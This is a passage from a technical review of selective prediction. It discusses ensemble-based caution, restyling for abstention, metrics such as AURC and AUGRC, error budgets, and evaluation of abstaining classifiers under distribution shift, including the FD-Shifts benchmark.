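If all the networks give the same estimates, the worst network is no worse than the average one, and changing k has no effect. The policy asks for help on an image of a boot only if the networks' estimates vary for the digits but are similar for asking for help.

Networks with different starting points agree about the help output because asking for help earned 0.25 on every training image. A network can fit that by setting the weights into the help output close to zero and its bias to 0.25, and it will then predict 0.25 for any image. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that this argument requires a training procedure that favors small weights. They used no weight decay (an explicit penalty on large weights) in the digit experiments, so the training algorithm itself would have to favor them. Training never determines how much reward the answer "3" should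 earn on an image of a boot, so the networks can give very different estimates for the digit outputs.

The estimates must disagree substantially for the policy to choose help. Suppose the estimates for the top digit are normally distributed with a mean of 0.8, and no other digit is worth considering. The lowest of 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so a 1-of-20 policy chooses help only if the standard deviation is above about 0.29. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the lowest estimate is typically about 0.71 and the policy answers.

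Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested how the amount of training data affects caution. They added random noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1%, 10% or all of the digits. With 1%, lowering k no longer made the policies more cautious, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help gives a steady reward. With 10%, lowering k had a stronger effect than with the full dataset. A lack of data therefore makes this method cautious only if the networks still have enough data to learn which action is safe.

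### Tasks without an obvious safe action

In a second digit task there was no help action. Naming digit a earned a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong, so "9" could earn 10 or lose 1.22, while "0" could earn 1 or lose 0.22. With ten equally common digits, the default reward for naming digit a is

0.1 · (a + 1) − 0.9 · (a + 2)/9 = −0.1

This is the same for every digit, so complete drift would not lead the system to favour any of them. Drift to a default therefore cannot explain why, on clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies limited their possible losses by choosing lower digits than the less pessimistic policies did.

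A simulated driving task gave a similar result. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and hitting one reduced the reward. In the test, they also appeared on the road. Policies that relied on the average estimate almost always drove at full speed. The pessimistic policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some networks in the ensemble had generalized the penalty from the ditches to the road.

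Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested the method again with a simulated robot that waters plants and receives feedback in only half of a room. The robot loses a point for watering a cactus, but in one experiment all the cacti were in the half without feedback, so it never observed the penalty. With a single reward model, it watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants.

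The researchers then placed cacti in both halves, added unfamiliar plants to the half without feedback and trained 500 reward models. The single-model policy rarely or never watered four of the five unfamiliar kinds, so nearly all the evidence comes from the fifth. The robot watered that kind 4.01 times per episode (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02), compared with 3.28 times for ordinary plants in the half with feedback. The network received each kind of plant as a three-digit binary code, and this kind's code differed from the cactus code in every digit. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that it therefore looked like a "super-plant". A network whose output drifted to a default on unfamiliar inputs would not have rated it so highly.

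The 1-of-10 policy watered this plant only 19% as often as the single-model policy, and watered ordinary plants slightly more. The 5-of-10 policy did almost as well, at 20%, so moderate pessimism was enough.

Newer systems use related ideas. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, propose an agent that plans against a range of plausible environments and becomes less cautious as it learns and narrows that range. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) describes a laboratory robot that measures its own uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. The paper presents it as a hypothesis that this disagreement grows with the error. Relying on an ensemble's most pessimistic estimate may also work poorly when its members are merely noisy. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from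 the scores of several unreliable judges. Taking the lowest score was less robust to the judges' noise than the paper's own method, which accounts for the range of possible rewards.

### Disagreement among restyled copies

A single network can also disagree with itself about altered copies of the same image. Mehra, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fly Neural Style Smoothing for Risk-Averse Domain Generalization*, used this to detect when a change of visual style might mislead a classifier. Their method restyles each test image to resemble the training data:

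1. It picks n training images at random, usually 10 or 15.
2. For each one, a second network redraws the test image with the colours and textures of that training image, keeping the content.
3. The classifier labels all n copies.
4. If the most common label's share of the copies is at least α, the system outputs that label. Otherwise it abstains.

The confidence score s(x) is the share of copies that receive the most common label. If eight of ten copies get the label "dog" and two get "horse", the score is 0.8. Ten copies allow only a few distinct scores, so many images tie and the system can reach only certain levels of coverage.

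Mehra and colleagues compared this score with softmax response on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on one style and tested it on the other three. For most training styles and levels of coverage, restyling gave higher accuracy on the images the classifier answered. The advantage was clearer when they also corrupted the test images or redrew them in the style of paintings. Unlike Kang and colleagues, they gave the standard classifier a threshold for abstaining, so their comparison is a fairer test of abstention.

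Part of the advantage came from better classification rather than better abstention. The restyled system was more accurate even when it classified every image, because restyling moves the test images closer to the classifier's training data. There is also direct evidence that the system abstained on images the classifier tended to get wrong. When it abstained on only a few images, the classifier's accuracy on them was much lower than its overall accuracy.

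Training the classifier to give consistent labels to restyled copies helped further. It raised the average accuracy over all levels of abstention from about 52% to 68% for a classifier trained only on photographs and tested on heavily corrupted images. But it also improved softmax response, and after this training Mehra and colleagues claim an advantage for their own score mainly under severe shifts.

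The method tests only whether a label stays the same when the image's style changes. A photograph of an eleventh animal species keeps the same unfamiliar shape in every restyled copy, so the network may give all the copies the same wrong label. Mehra and colleagues also offer no guarantee against arbitrary style changes.

### Comparing drift with disagreement

Drift lowers a network's estimated reward for answering, whereas choosing against the worst members of an ensemble exploits differences between estimates. With rewards of +1, −4 and 0, the two mechanisms would act as follows on an unfamiliar image:

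| Estimated reward for the top class | One reward predictor | Worst members of an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| near −3.5 in every network | abstains | abstains |
| high in some networks, negative in others | depends on the network | abstains |
| high in every network | answers | answers |

The second row shows the case where an ensemble is worth the extra computation. Training was slow in the digit experiments, where each set of 2,000 small networks took about 50 hours on a graphics processor. A reward predictor needs only one network, but its designer has to check that the default favours abstaining.

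Neither mechanism helps in the third row, and ensembles sometimes agree on wrong answers. Rocha and colleagues tested ensembles on a radial chirp, a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre, and found them confidently wrong on many points far from the training data. Löhr and colleagues found a similar weakness in existing methods using corrupted blood-cell images.

### Why one network rarely asked for help

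The drift hypothesis does not easily explain the results on the digit task. With ten equally common digits, the default reward is 0.1 for naming any digit and 0.25 for help, so a network that drifted far enough toward these defaults on clothing images should ask for help. A single network did so on under 2% of them. The loss function cannot explain this, because both groups trained their reward predictors with squared error, but other differences between their experiments might.

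One possible explanation is the low reward for help. Multiplying the rewards in the digit task by 5 and subtracting 4 gives +1 for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one, as in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. The reward for help is then −2.75, compared with 0 in their experiment, and only 0.75 above the default of −3.5. An estimate that starts at +1 for the top class has to drift 83% of the way to its default before help becomes the better choice, compared with 22% in their experiment.

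The network also chooses help only when the value for help exceeds all ten digit estimates. Suppose the estimates have fully drifted to 0.1 on average, but each still varies with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the variations are independent and normal, all ten estimates fall below help's 0.25 only 18% of the time.

The type of image may also matter. Kang and colleagues stated their hypothesis for covariate shift, where the rule that links inputs to labels still applies. A coat shown to a digit classifier falls outside that case because no digit is the right label for it. A coat also fills much more of the image than a pen stroke, which could give its features a larger norm, as impulse noise did for faces.

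The networks also differed. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' networks for the digit task narrowed to 50 and then 15 units before the output, and Kang and colleagues' theory predicts stronger shrinkage in wider and deeper networks. Kang and colleagues used weight decay in their digit networks, while Mohammedalamen and colleagues did not. The lack of weight decay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues also observed drift without it on the home and office objects.

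None of these explanations has been tested, but the first would be easy to check with Mohammedalamen and colleagues' existing networks. On their scale, the payoff for abstaining in the other experiment corresponds to 0.8. If the largest estimate is below 0.8 on most clothing images but on few digits, a single network would have been cautious with a higher payoff for help. If it is usually above 0.8 on clothing, the outputs barely drifted, and the cause must lie in the images or the networks.

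## How selective prediction is scored

The simplest way to score a selective classifier is by its selective risk at a fixed coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, reports it at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The ranking of two systems can change with coverage. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers had fewer errors than SelectiveNet at 80% coverage and more at 70%. Researchers who want a single number therefore usually combine results across all coverages.

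### Scores that combine all thresholds

Sort N test inputs from highest confidence to lowest, and let Rₖ be the selective risk when the system answers the first k. Let r be the error rate at full coverage.

- **AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of R₁ to R_N. Lower is better.
- **E-AURC**, or excess AURC, is AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking, which puts every error below every correct answer. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) defines it and approximates the AURC of a perfect ranking by r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).
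- **AUROC for errors** is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for a random one.
- **AUGRC**, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is the average of Rₖ · k/N. This product, the generalized risk, is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They argue that selective risk suits a patient who has received the system's prediction for a scan and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. They say generalized risk suits a developer comparing systems, because it measures how often any input will lead to an undetected error.

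Inputs with tied scores need an ordering convention. *ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk over random orderings of those inputs, so the result doesn't depend on their order in the file.

### What one confident error does

The ten-input example has errors at ranks 6, 9 and 10. Its selective risks add up to 0.957, so AURC is 0.096. The generalized risk is 0 for the first five coverages, 0.1 for the next three, then 0.2 and 0.3, so AUGRC is 0.08. The table shows this ranking and a second one in which the error at rank 6 moves to rank 1 and the five correct answers above it each drop one place. It also shows a less accurate classifier that makes four errors.

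| Errors at ranks | Accuracy | Selective risk at 50% coverage | Selective risk at 80% coverage | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9, 10 | 70% | 0% | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.096 | 0.031 | 0.08 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 20% | 12.5% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.13 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.194 | 0.22 |

AURC more than triples when one error is moved, while AUGRC rises by about 60%. The selective risk does not change at coverages of 60% and above.

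AURC gives the most weight to errors on the most confident answers, because an error at rank j counts in every selective risk from Rⱼ onwards and the early risks average over very few answers. An error at rank j adds (1/j + … + 1/N)/N to AURC. With ten inputs, that is 0.293 at rank 1, 0.065 at rank 6 and 0.010 at rank 10. The same error adds (N − j + 1)/N² to AUGRC, which falls in equal steps from 0.10 at rank 1 to 0.01 at rank 10. In a test set of 10,000 images, an error on the most confident image counts 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

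A random ranking of seven correct answers and three errors has an expected AURC of 0.3. The ranking with the confident error has a worse AURC than this, even though it places the correct answer above the error in two out of three pairs. The classifier with four errors is less accurate and ranks its answers no better than chance, yet it scores better on both AURC and E-AURC than the one with the confident error.

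### The requirements of Traub and colleagues

Traub and colleagues constructed a similar reversal with 20 predictions. They set five requirements for a score that combines all thresholds:

1. It depends on both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the ranking.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It measures the ranking by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one.
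4. It works with any confidence score, including one that doesn't come from the classifier's own output.
5. It works with measures of error other than right or wrong.

AURC and E-AURC both fail requirements 2 and 3. AUROC does not measure accuracy and works only if each answer is either right or wrong. Traub and colleagues also reject the log-likelihood and the Brier score, which evaluate the class probabilities themselves, because both mix calibration with ranking. By their account, only AUGRC meets all five requirements. Since they wrote both the requirements and the score, their conclusion will persuade only readers who accept the requirements. The third requirement is the most open to dispute.

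For right-or-wrong errors and a classifier of accuracy a, they derive

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For two inputs drawn at random, AUGRC is the probability that the classifier gets the first one wrong and is more confident about it than about the second. The case where the second answer is right contributes a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC), where a is the classifier's accuracy. The case where both are wrong contributes ½(1 − a)², because the first has the higher confidence half the time. A perfect ranking leaves only the second term, and a random ranking gives ½(1 − a).

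The formula gives the area under a continuous curve, which is 0.065 for the original ranking and 0.115 for the ranking with the confident error. The ten-point averages in the table are both 0.015 higher, a difference that shrinks toward zero as the test set grows.

### How the rankings of methods changed

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. They averaged the ranks over 500 resamples of each test set to check that the differences were not due to chance in the test data. The top three confidence scores differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets.

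On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the abstention score of Deep Gamblers rose from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC, while a score based on Monte Carlo dropout fell from fifth to seventh. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking, but it made a few of its 446 errors at very high confidence. Traub and colleagues found that the images behind these few errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC may therefore penalize a classifier for faults in the test labels.

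The choice of score did not change the rank of any of the 13 methods on the ordinary test data of Camelyon17, a collection of cancer slides. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Softmax response came twelfth on CIFAR-10 under both scores, with an AUGRC of 0.0049 compared with 0.0044 for Deep Gamblers. Averaged over all coverages, that means 49 undetected errors per 10,000 images instead of 44.

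### The case for keeping AURC

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. A developer who cares about the error rate among answers but doesn't know the coverage in advance has good reason to use AURC.

On this view, the heavy weight on confident errors is appropriate, because raising the threshold cannot remove them without removing nearly everything else. Suppose a regulator caps selective risk at 10%. The original ten-input system is then allowed to answer five inputs. The system with the confident error is not allowed to answer any, because its selective risk never falls below 12.5%, which is hard to tell from an AUGRC of 0.13.

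One argument for AURC over AUROC is that AUROC does not reflect the classifier's performance, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends AURC for comparing methods that change the classifier itself, since AUROC could give a higher score to a method that makes more mistakes but ranks them well. It adds that coverage determines operating cost, because each abstention requires a human expert, a larger model or a more conservative decision.

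AURC doesn't show whether a better result comes from accuracy or ranking. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) acknowledges this limitation and also reports coverage at a fixed accuracy. Researchers still commonly use AURC, including for language models, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026).

### Estimating AURC from a finite test set

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out what AURC estimates. Let G(x) be the share of the population with a confidence no higher than that of x. The system answers x at every coverage u from 1 − G(x) to 1, and at coverage u an error on x has a weight of 1/u. Integrating 1/u over that range gives −ln(1 − G(x)), so

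AURC = E[ −ln(1 − G(X)) · ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

The AURC weights average 1. They are 0.69 at the median confidence and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, with no upper limit. AURC gives extra weight to the inputs on which the classifier is most confident, whereas CVaR gives it to the inputs with the highest losses.

A test set doesn't reveal G exactly. Zhou and colleagues analyse two estimates of the weight. For an input whose rank is q, counting up from the least confident of n inputs, they are

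1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − q + 1)

and

−ln( 1 − q/(n + 1) )

The sum of fractions gives the usual AURC, and the logarithm always gives a lower value. Both are biased on a finite sample but approach the true AURC as the sample grows. On the original ten-input ranking, they give 0.096 and 0.090. With the confident error, the gap widens to 0.324 and 0.269, because ten inputs give little information about how high that error would rank in the population.

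Zhou and colleagues also used AURC as a loss for fine-tuning networks. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares the weights in this loss to those in the inverse focal loss, which emphasises examples on which the network is already confident. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, which uses only 917 images, reports AURC separately for each held-out part of the data, partly because of the bias and variance in small samples.

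Selective risk is hardest to estimate at low coverage, where few answers remain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that, for a threshold fixed in advance and n answered inputs, the measured selective risk differs from the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 test inputs, the measured risk is therefore within 4.8 percentage points of the true risk at 80% coverage and within 13.6 points at 10% coverage, each with at least 95% probability. The bound is loose when errors are rare, but the difference in precision is still a problem for AURC, which gives both coverages equal weight.

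### The gap to a perfect ranking

An area score doesn't show at which coverage a system falls short, or why. Rabanser and Papernot address both questions with the selective-classification gap. At each coverage, the gap is the accuracy a perfect ranking would give minus the system's accuracy on the inputs it answers.

In the original ten-input example, only the error at rank 6 is misplaced, which raises the risk above that of the ideal ranking at 60% and 70% coverage. The average difference over the ten coverages is 0.031, which is the E-AURC. In general, E-AURC is the area between the actual and ideal risk-coverage curves.

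Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of several terms, which they group under five sources:

- **Label noise:** the average error that even the best possible classifier would make on the answered inputs.
- **A limited classifier:** the extra error of the actual classifier on those inputs, compared with the best possible one.
- **Ranking error:** the accuracy lost because the system does not answer the inputs on which it is most likely to be right.
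- **Sampling error:** chance in a test set of n inputs, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- **Practical imperfections:** mainly incomplete training and distribution shift, but also tied scores and a threshold set on too little data.

This sum, which they call an error budget, cannot divide a measured gap among its causes. Label noise and the classifier's extra error, both averaged over the answered inputs, add up to the selective risk, and the gap can never exceed that risk. A poor ranking lets in harder inputs, which raises both terms, so the sum counts its effect twice. At full coverage the gap is always zero, even if the labels are noisy. The five sources are more useful as a list of possible causes, which one can test by changing one thing at a time.

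A perfect ranking may also be impossible. For the smudged digits, of which 60% are 4s, it would have to put the real 4s above the real 9s, although nothing in the images tells them apart.

### Why recalibration hardly changes the ranking

A strictly increasing adjustment to the scores does not change the ranking, so it cannot reduce the gap. Some recalibration methods can increase it. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score in an interval the same new value, so the system has to choose at random among the tied inputs. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for selective classification.

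With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by softmax response, as in the eleven-class example in the first section. This can happen when one input has a single logit close behind its top logit and the other has several that are further behind. With two classes, the softmax response depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the input with the larger gap ranks higher at every temperature.

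Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs have equal responses only at isolated temperatures, if at all. This doesn't prove that swaps are rare, because two inputs that have changed places stay in the new order until their responses cross again. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 therefore swaps every pair whose responses cross once in between.

The experimental evidence is stronger. Temperature scaling improved calibration on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of cars, but it did not reduce the gap. Traub and colleagues got a similar result on CIFAR-100, where the AUGRC was 0.0548 with temperature scaling and 0.0546 with softmax response alone.

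Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap slightly and ensembles reduced it most. Rabanser and Papernot trained small networks to predict a classifier's errors, and the results suggest a reason for this difference. On CIFAR-10, the networks predicted errors little better than the confidence scores did. On CIFAR-100, they improved on softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, but not on Self-Adaptive Training or ensembles. On the car photographs, they improved on every method except ensembles.

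### Noise, capacity and shift

Rabanser and Papernot tested the other sources first on "two moons", an artificial dataset of points forming two interlocking crescents. They added noise until the crescents overlapped, and they compared models ranging from logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, to a small neural network. Weaker models had larger gaps, and so did smaller networks on CIFAR-100 and the car photographs.

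To study distribution shift, Rabanser and Papernot trained on the original crescents and then sheared, rotated or moved the test points. Each point kept its label, so a location that had belonged to one crescent could now belong to the other, which is more than a covariate shift by the definition used here. The curves fell further below the ideal, as they did on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and on Camelyon17 slides from a new hospital. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs under such shifts.

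A higher E-AURC after a distribution shift does not by itself show that the ranking got worse, because a shift usually adds errors and E-AURC depends on the error rate. For a random ranking on a large test set with error rate r, E-AURC is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.049 at an error rate of 5% and 0.250 at 30%, although the ranking is equally uninformative in both cases. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, therefore divides E-AURC by its value for a random ranking, so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

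This correction makes a difference in Rabanser and Papernot's small test of language models. They gave multiple-choice questions to the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 and used softmax response on the first token of the answer. The last column applies the correction to their figures.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC relative to a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
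| 4 billion | ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| 12 billion | ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| 4 billion | MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 12 billion | MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

Rabanser and Papernot report that the larger model has a smaller gap, but it does no better than the smaller model when each is compared with a random ranking. Its smaller gap seems to come entirely from making fewer errors. For the smaller model on MMLU, E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest, with the quarters defined by the agreement between people and language models. Accuracy presumably also differed a great deal between these quarters, so the contrast probably overstates the difference in ranking.

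### The deployed threshold and the cost of an error

A deployed system uses one threshold, but an area score mostly describes thresholds the system will never use. A clinic that needs 80% coverage would get the same selective risk from the ten-input system with the confident error as from the original, although their AURCs are very different. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant.

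Area scores also don't show whether a particular threshold is well placed. Squaring every confidence score changes how many inputs pass a fixed threshold but leaves the area scores unchanged. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) instead evaluates systems at one stated threshold. It measures accuracy on the answered inputs separately for each predicted class and each true class, and ranks a system that abstains above one whose accuracy falls below the stated level. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) uses abstention for a different purpose, training a selector so that the confidences on answered inputs are better calibrated. A score based only on ranking cannot measure that calibration.

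Standard AURC and AUGRC also treat all errors alike. Neither score would change if the error at rank 6 were a missed cancer instead of an unnecessary recall. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with the same sequence of right and wrong answers get equal AURC and E-AURC scores, however severe their errors are, and that AURC can give the better score to the system with the lower utility. AUGRC can weight errors by severity instead of counting them, provided that someone has set the weights, but it still averages over every threshold.

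If the costs are known, the generalized risk leads directly to a decision. With a loss of 1 per error and c per abstention, the average loss per input is

generalized risk + c · (1 − coverage)

With an abstention penalty of c = 0.2, the original ten-input system has its lowest average loss, 0.10, when it answers five inputs. The system with the confident error has its lowest average loss, 0.14, when it answers eight. If the penalty is 0.05, the original system should still answer five, but the other should answer none.

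## Testing selective prediction on shifted data

A threshold chosen on past data works only if future inputs resemble past ones. Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and makes 16 errors, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. After the data shift, the system might still answer 800 of the next 1,000 inputs but make 120 errors, which raises selective risk to 15%. Or it might answer only 200 and make 4 errors, which keeps selective risk at 2% but cuts coverage to 20%.

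Someone who monitored only selective risk would notice the 120 errors but miss the collapse in coverage. If each error has a loss of 1 and each abstention a loss of 0.2, the two outcomes are about equally bad. The total loss rises from 56 before the shift to 160 with the 120 errors or 164 with the 800 abstentions.

### Three causes of failure

A shift can cause the classifier to make more errors, make the confidence score worse at ranking them, or make the old threshold unsuitable. The answered inputs alone don't show which of these happened, so it helps to know how many errors the classifier would have made on the inputs where it abstained. Suppose that before the shift it would have made 64 errors on those inputs, for a total of 80 errors on all 1,000 inputs.

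| Inputs answered after the shift | Errors among answers | Errors avoided by abstaining | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 120 | 180 | the classifier |
| 800 | 120 | 30 | the ranking |
| 200 | 4 | 76 | the threshold |
| 200 | 4 | 396 | the classifier |

Suppose a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 shifted inputs, gets 120 of those answers wrong, and abstains on the other 200 inputs. If it would have been wrong on 180 of the abstentions, its predictions are wrong on 300 inputs in total. Even a perfect ranking would leave 100 errors among the 800 answers, so a better confidence score could prevent at most 20 of the 120. If it would have been wrong on only 30 of the abstentions, the error rate is 15% among both answers and abstentions, so the score no longer separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. A perfect ranking would have left no errors at this coverage.

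The last two rows look the same from the answers alone. In the row with 76 errors avoided, the classifier is as accurate as before and only its confidence has dropped, so a lower threshold could restore the old performance if the confidence ranking is intact. In the row with 396 avoided, the classifier is wrong on 400 inputs. Answering 800 would produce at least 200 errors, so much lower coverage is the right response.

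Rabanser and Papernot found that the distance from a perfect ranking grows with the severity of the shift, and they recommend combining abstention with a separate method for detecting shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of image networks for Earth observation, suggests why a separate method may be necessary, since confidence could not reveal the shift in its experiments. The accuracy gained by abstaining on the least confident 10% of images shrank to zero as the shift became more severe. Abstaining lowered accuracy for the most overconfident networks, because they had classified the discarded images correctly more often than the rest.

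*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives an exact condition for avoiding this. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on answered inputs if and only if, for every pair of thresholds a < b, the classifier is right no more often on inputs scoring at least a but below b than on inputs scoring b or above. The proof uses the fact that accuracy on inputs scoring a or above is a weighted average of the accuracies in those two ranges, so dropping the lower range reduces accuracy if that range is the more accurate one.

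Doku tested the condition on film recommendations, using the number of past observations as a confidence score. The score worked well when errors came from a lack of data, as with new users. When the test data came from a later period, it produced as many violations of the condition as random abstention. A user with hundreds of old ratings may have since changed tastes. Using ensemble disagreement or features that measured how recent the data were reduced the violations from three to one or two. Doku recommends checking the condition on held-out data before deployment, but a check on data from before a shift cannot show that the condition will still hold afterwards.

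### Choices in the test protocol

A risk-coverage curve for shifted data uses the new labels to measure the risk at every threshold. It shows what a score could achieve with a well-chosen threshold, so AURC and AUGRC cannot detect a threshold that no longer fits. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, adds a stricter test. It chose one threshold for each method using 3,695 held-out answers from one model, then applied that threshold unchanged to answers from a different model, OpenAI's o3, on five datasets.

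A developer can also reset the threshold after the shift without labels, by choosing the value that restores the old coverage on new inputs. This would repair the system with 76 errors among its abstentions. But the system with 396 was right to abstain more often, and resetting its threshold would make it give hundreds of wrong answers.

Researchers must also choose whether to test each shift alone or mix shifted inputs with familiar ones. The mixture matters most when it includes classes the classifier never trained on, because any answer on such an input is an error. Suppose 20% of the inputs belong to unknown classes and the classifier is right on 90% of the rest. It is then right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all inputs, so zero selective risk is possible only up to 72% coverage. At a higher coverage c, the lowest possible selective risk is 1 − 0.72/c. The table shows the same calculation for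 other mixtures.

| Share of unknown-class inputs | Highest coverage with zero risk | Lowest risk at 80% coverage | Risk at full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 0% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 72% | 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 45% | 43.8% | 55% |

If a classifier gets 10% of inputs from known classes wrong, a selective risk of 10% at 80% coverage is the best possible result when a fifth of the inputs are from unknown classes, but no better than random abstention when none are. Results from different mixtures cannot be compared without adjusting for the share of inputs from unknown classes.

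Research on outlier detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, instead scores a system on whether it separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, regardless of whether the classifier is right. In the 20% mixture, a perfect outlier detector would abstain on every unknown-class input and answer the other 80%, with a selective risk of 10%, the lowest possible at this coverage. But if a hospital needed a lower error rate, the detector could not be used to choose which of the remaining answers to withhold.

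Two of the main studies count any answer on an unknown-class input as an error but treat errors on familiar inputs differently. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) keeps them all. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) removes familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong from every test with unknown classes, to keep the focus on the new classes. In the 20% mixture, removing them would leave 72 correct answers for every 20 unknown-class inputs and raise the maximum coverage at zero risk from 72% to 78%.

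### Question answering with two sources

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, found a failure that appears only when a test set mixes questions from different datasets. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, to answer by selecting a stretch of words from the passage. Each test set combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, including questions about news articles and trivia. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 40% to 48% in four of the other datasets and 18% in the fifth.

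The model's softmax response was lower on unfamiliar questions, but not low enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a value of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A threshold that suits SQuAD therefore accepts too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. This model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five largest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, which was never the one used in the test. The table shows averages over all 20 pairings of training and test datasets.

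| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Random forest, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Random forest, SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Random forest with dropout features, SQuAD and another dataset | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

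Training the random forest on SQuAD alone gave 5.5 of the 7.9 extra points of coverage at 80% accuracy, so most of its gain did not depend on training on unfamiliar questions. Averaging over dropout runs did slightly better still, but took 30 times the computation. Without passage length as a feature, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage lengths differ widely between the datasets, so the forest probably used them partly to identify which dataset a question came from.

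When all the test questions came from one source, familiar or unfamiliar, the random forest's advantage over softmax response almost disappeared. Within each source, softmax response ranked questions about as well as the random forest did. But the same softmax value corresponded to different accuracy in each source, a problem that testing the sources separately would have missed.

Kamath and colleagues used the test labels to find the threshold for 80% accuracy, so the coverage figures do not show whether a threshold set in advance would hold. In one pairing, they examined 100 confident answers that the dataset marked wrong and found that 62% were valid alternatives or differed only in where the answer began or ended, so some of the counted errors were not really errors. The random forest also lost its advantage when the researchers had questions from the test source itself. Adding those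 questions to BERT's training data and keeping softmax response as the score then worked better.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to find out whether any confidence score works across many kinds of shift. It includes six image collections and several types of shift:

- **Subclass shift:** new varieties of a known class, such as an ape breed missing from training, or slides from a new hospital.
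- **Corruption:** 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise and blur, at five intensities.
- **Similar new classes:** for example, an animal that is neither an ape nor a bear, given to a classifier that knows only those two.
- **Very different new classes:** for example, house numbers given to the same classifier.

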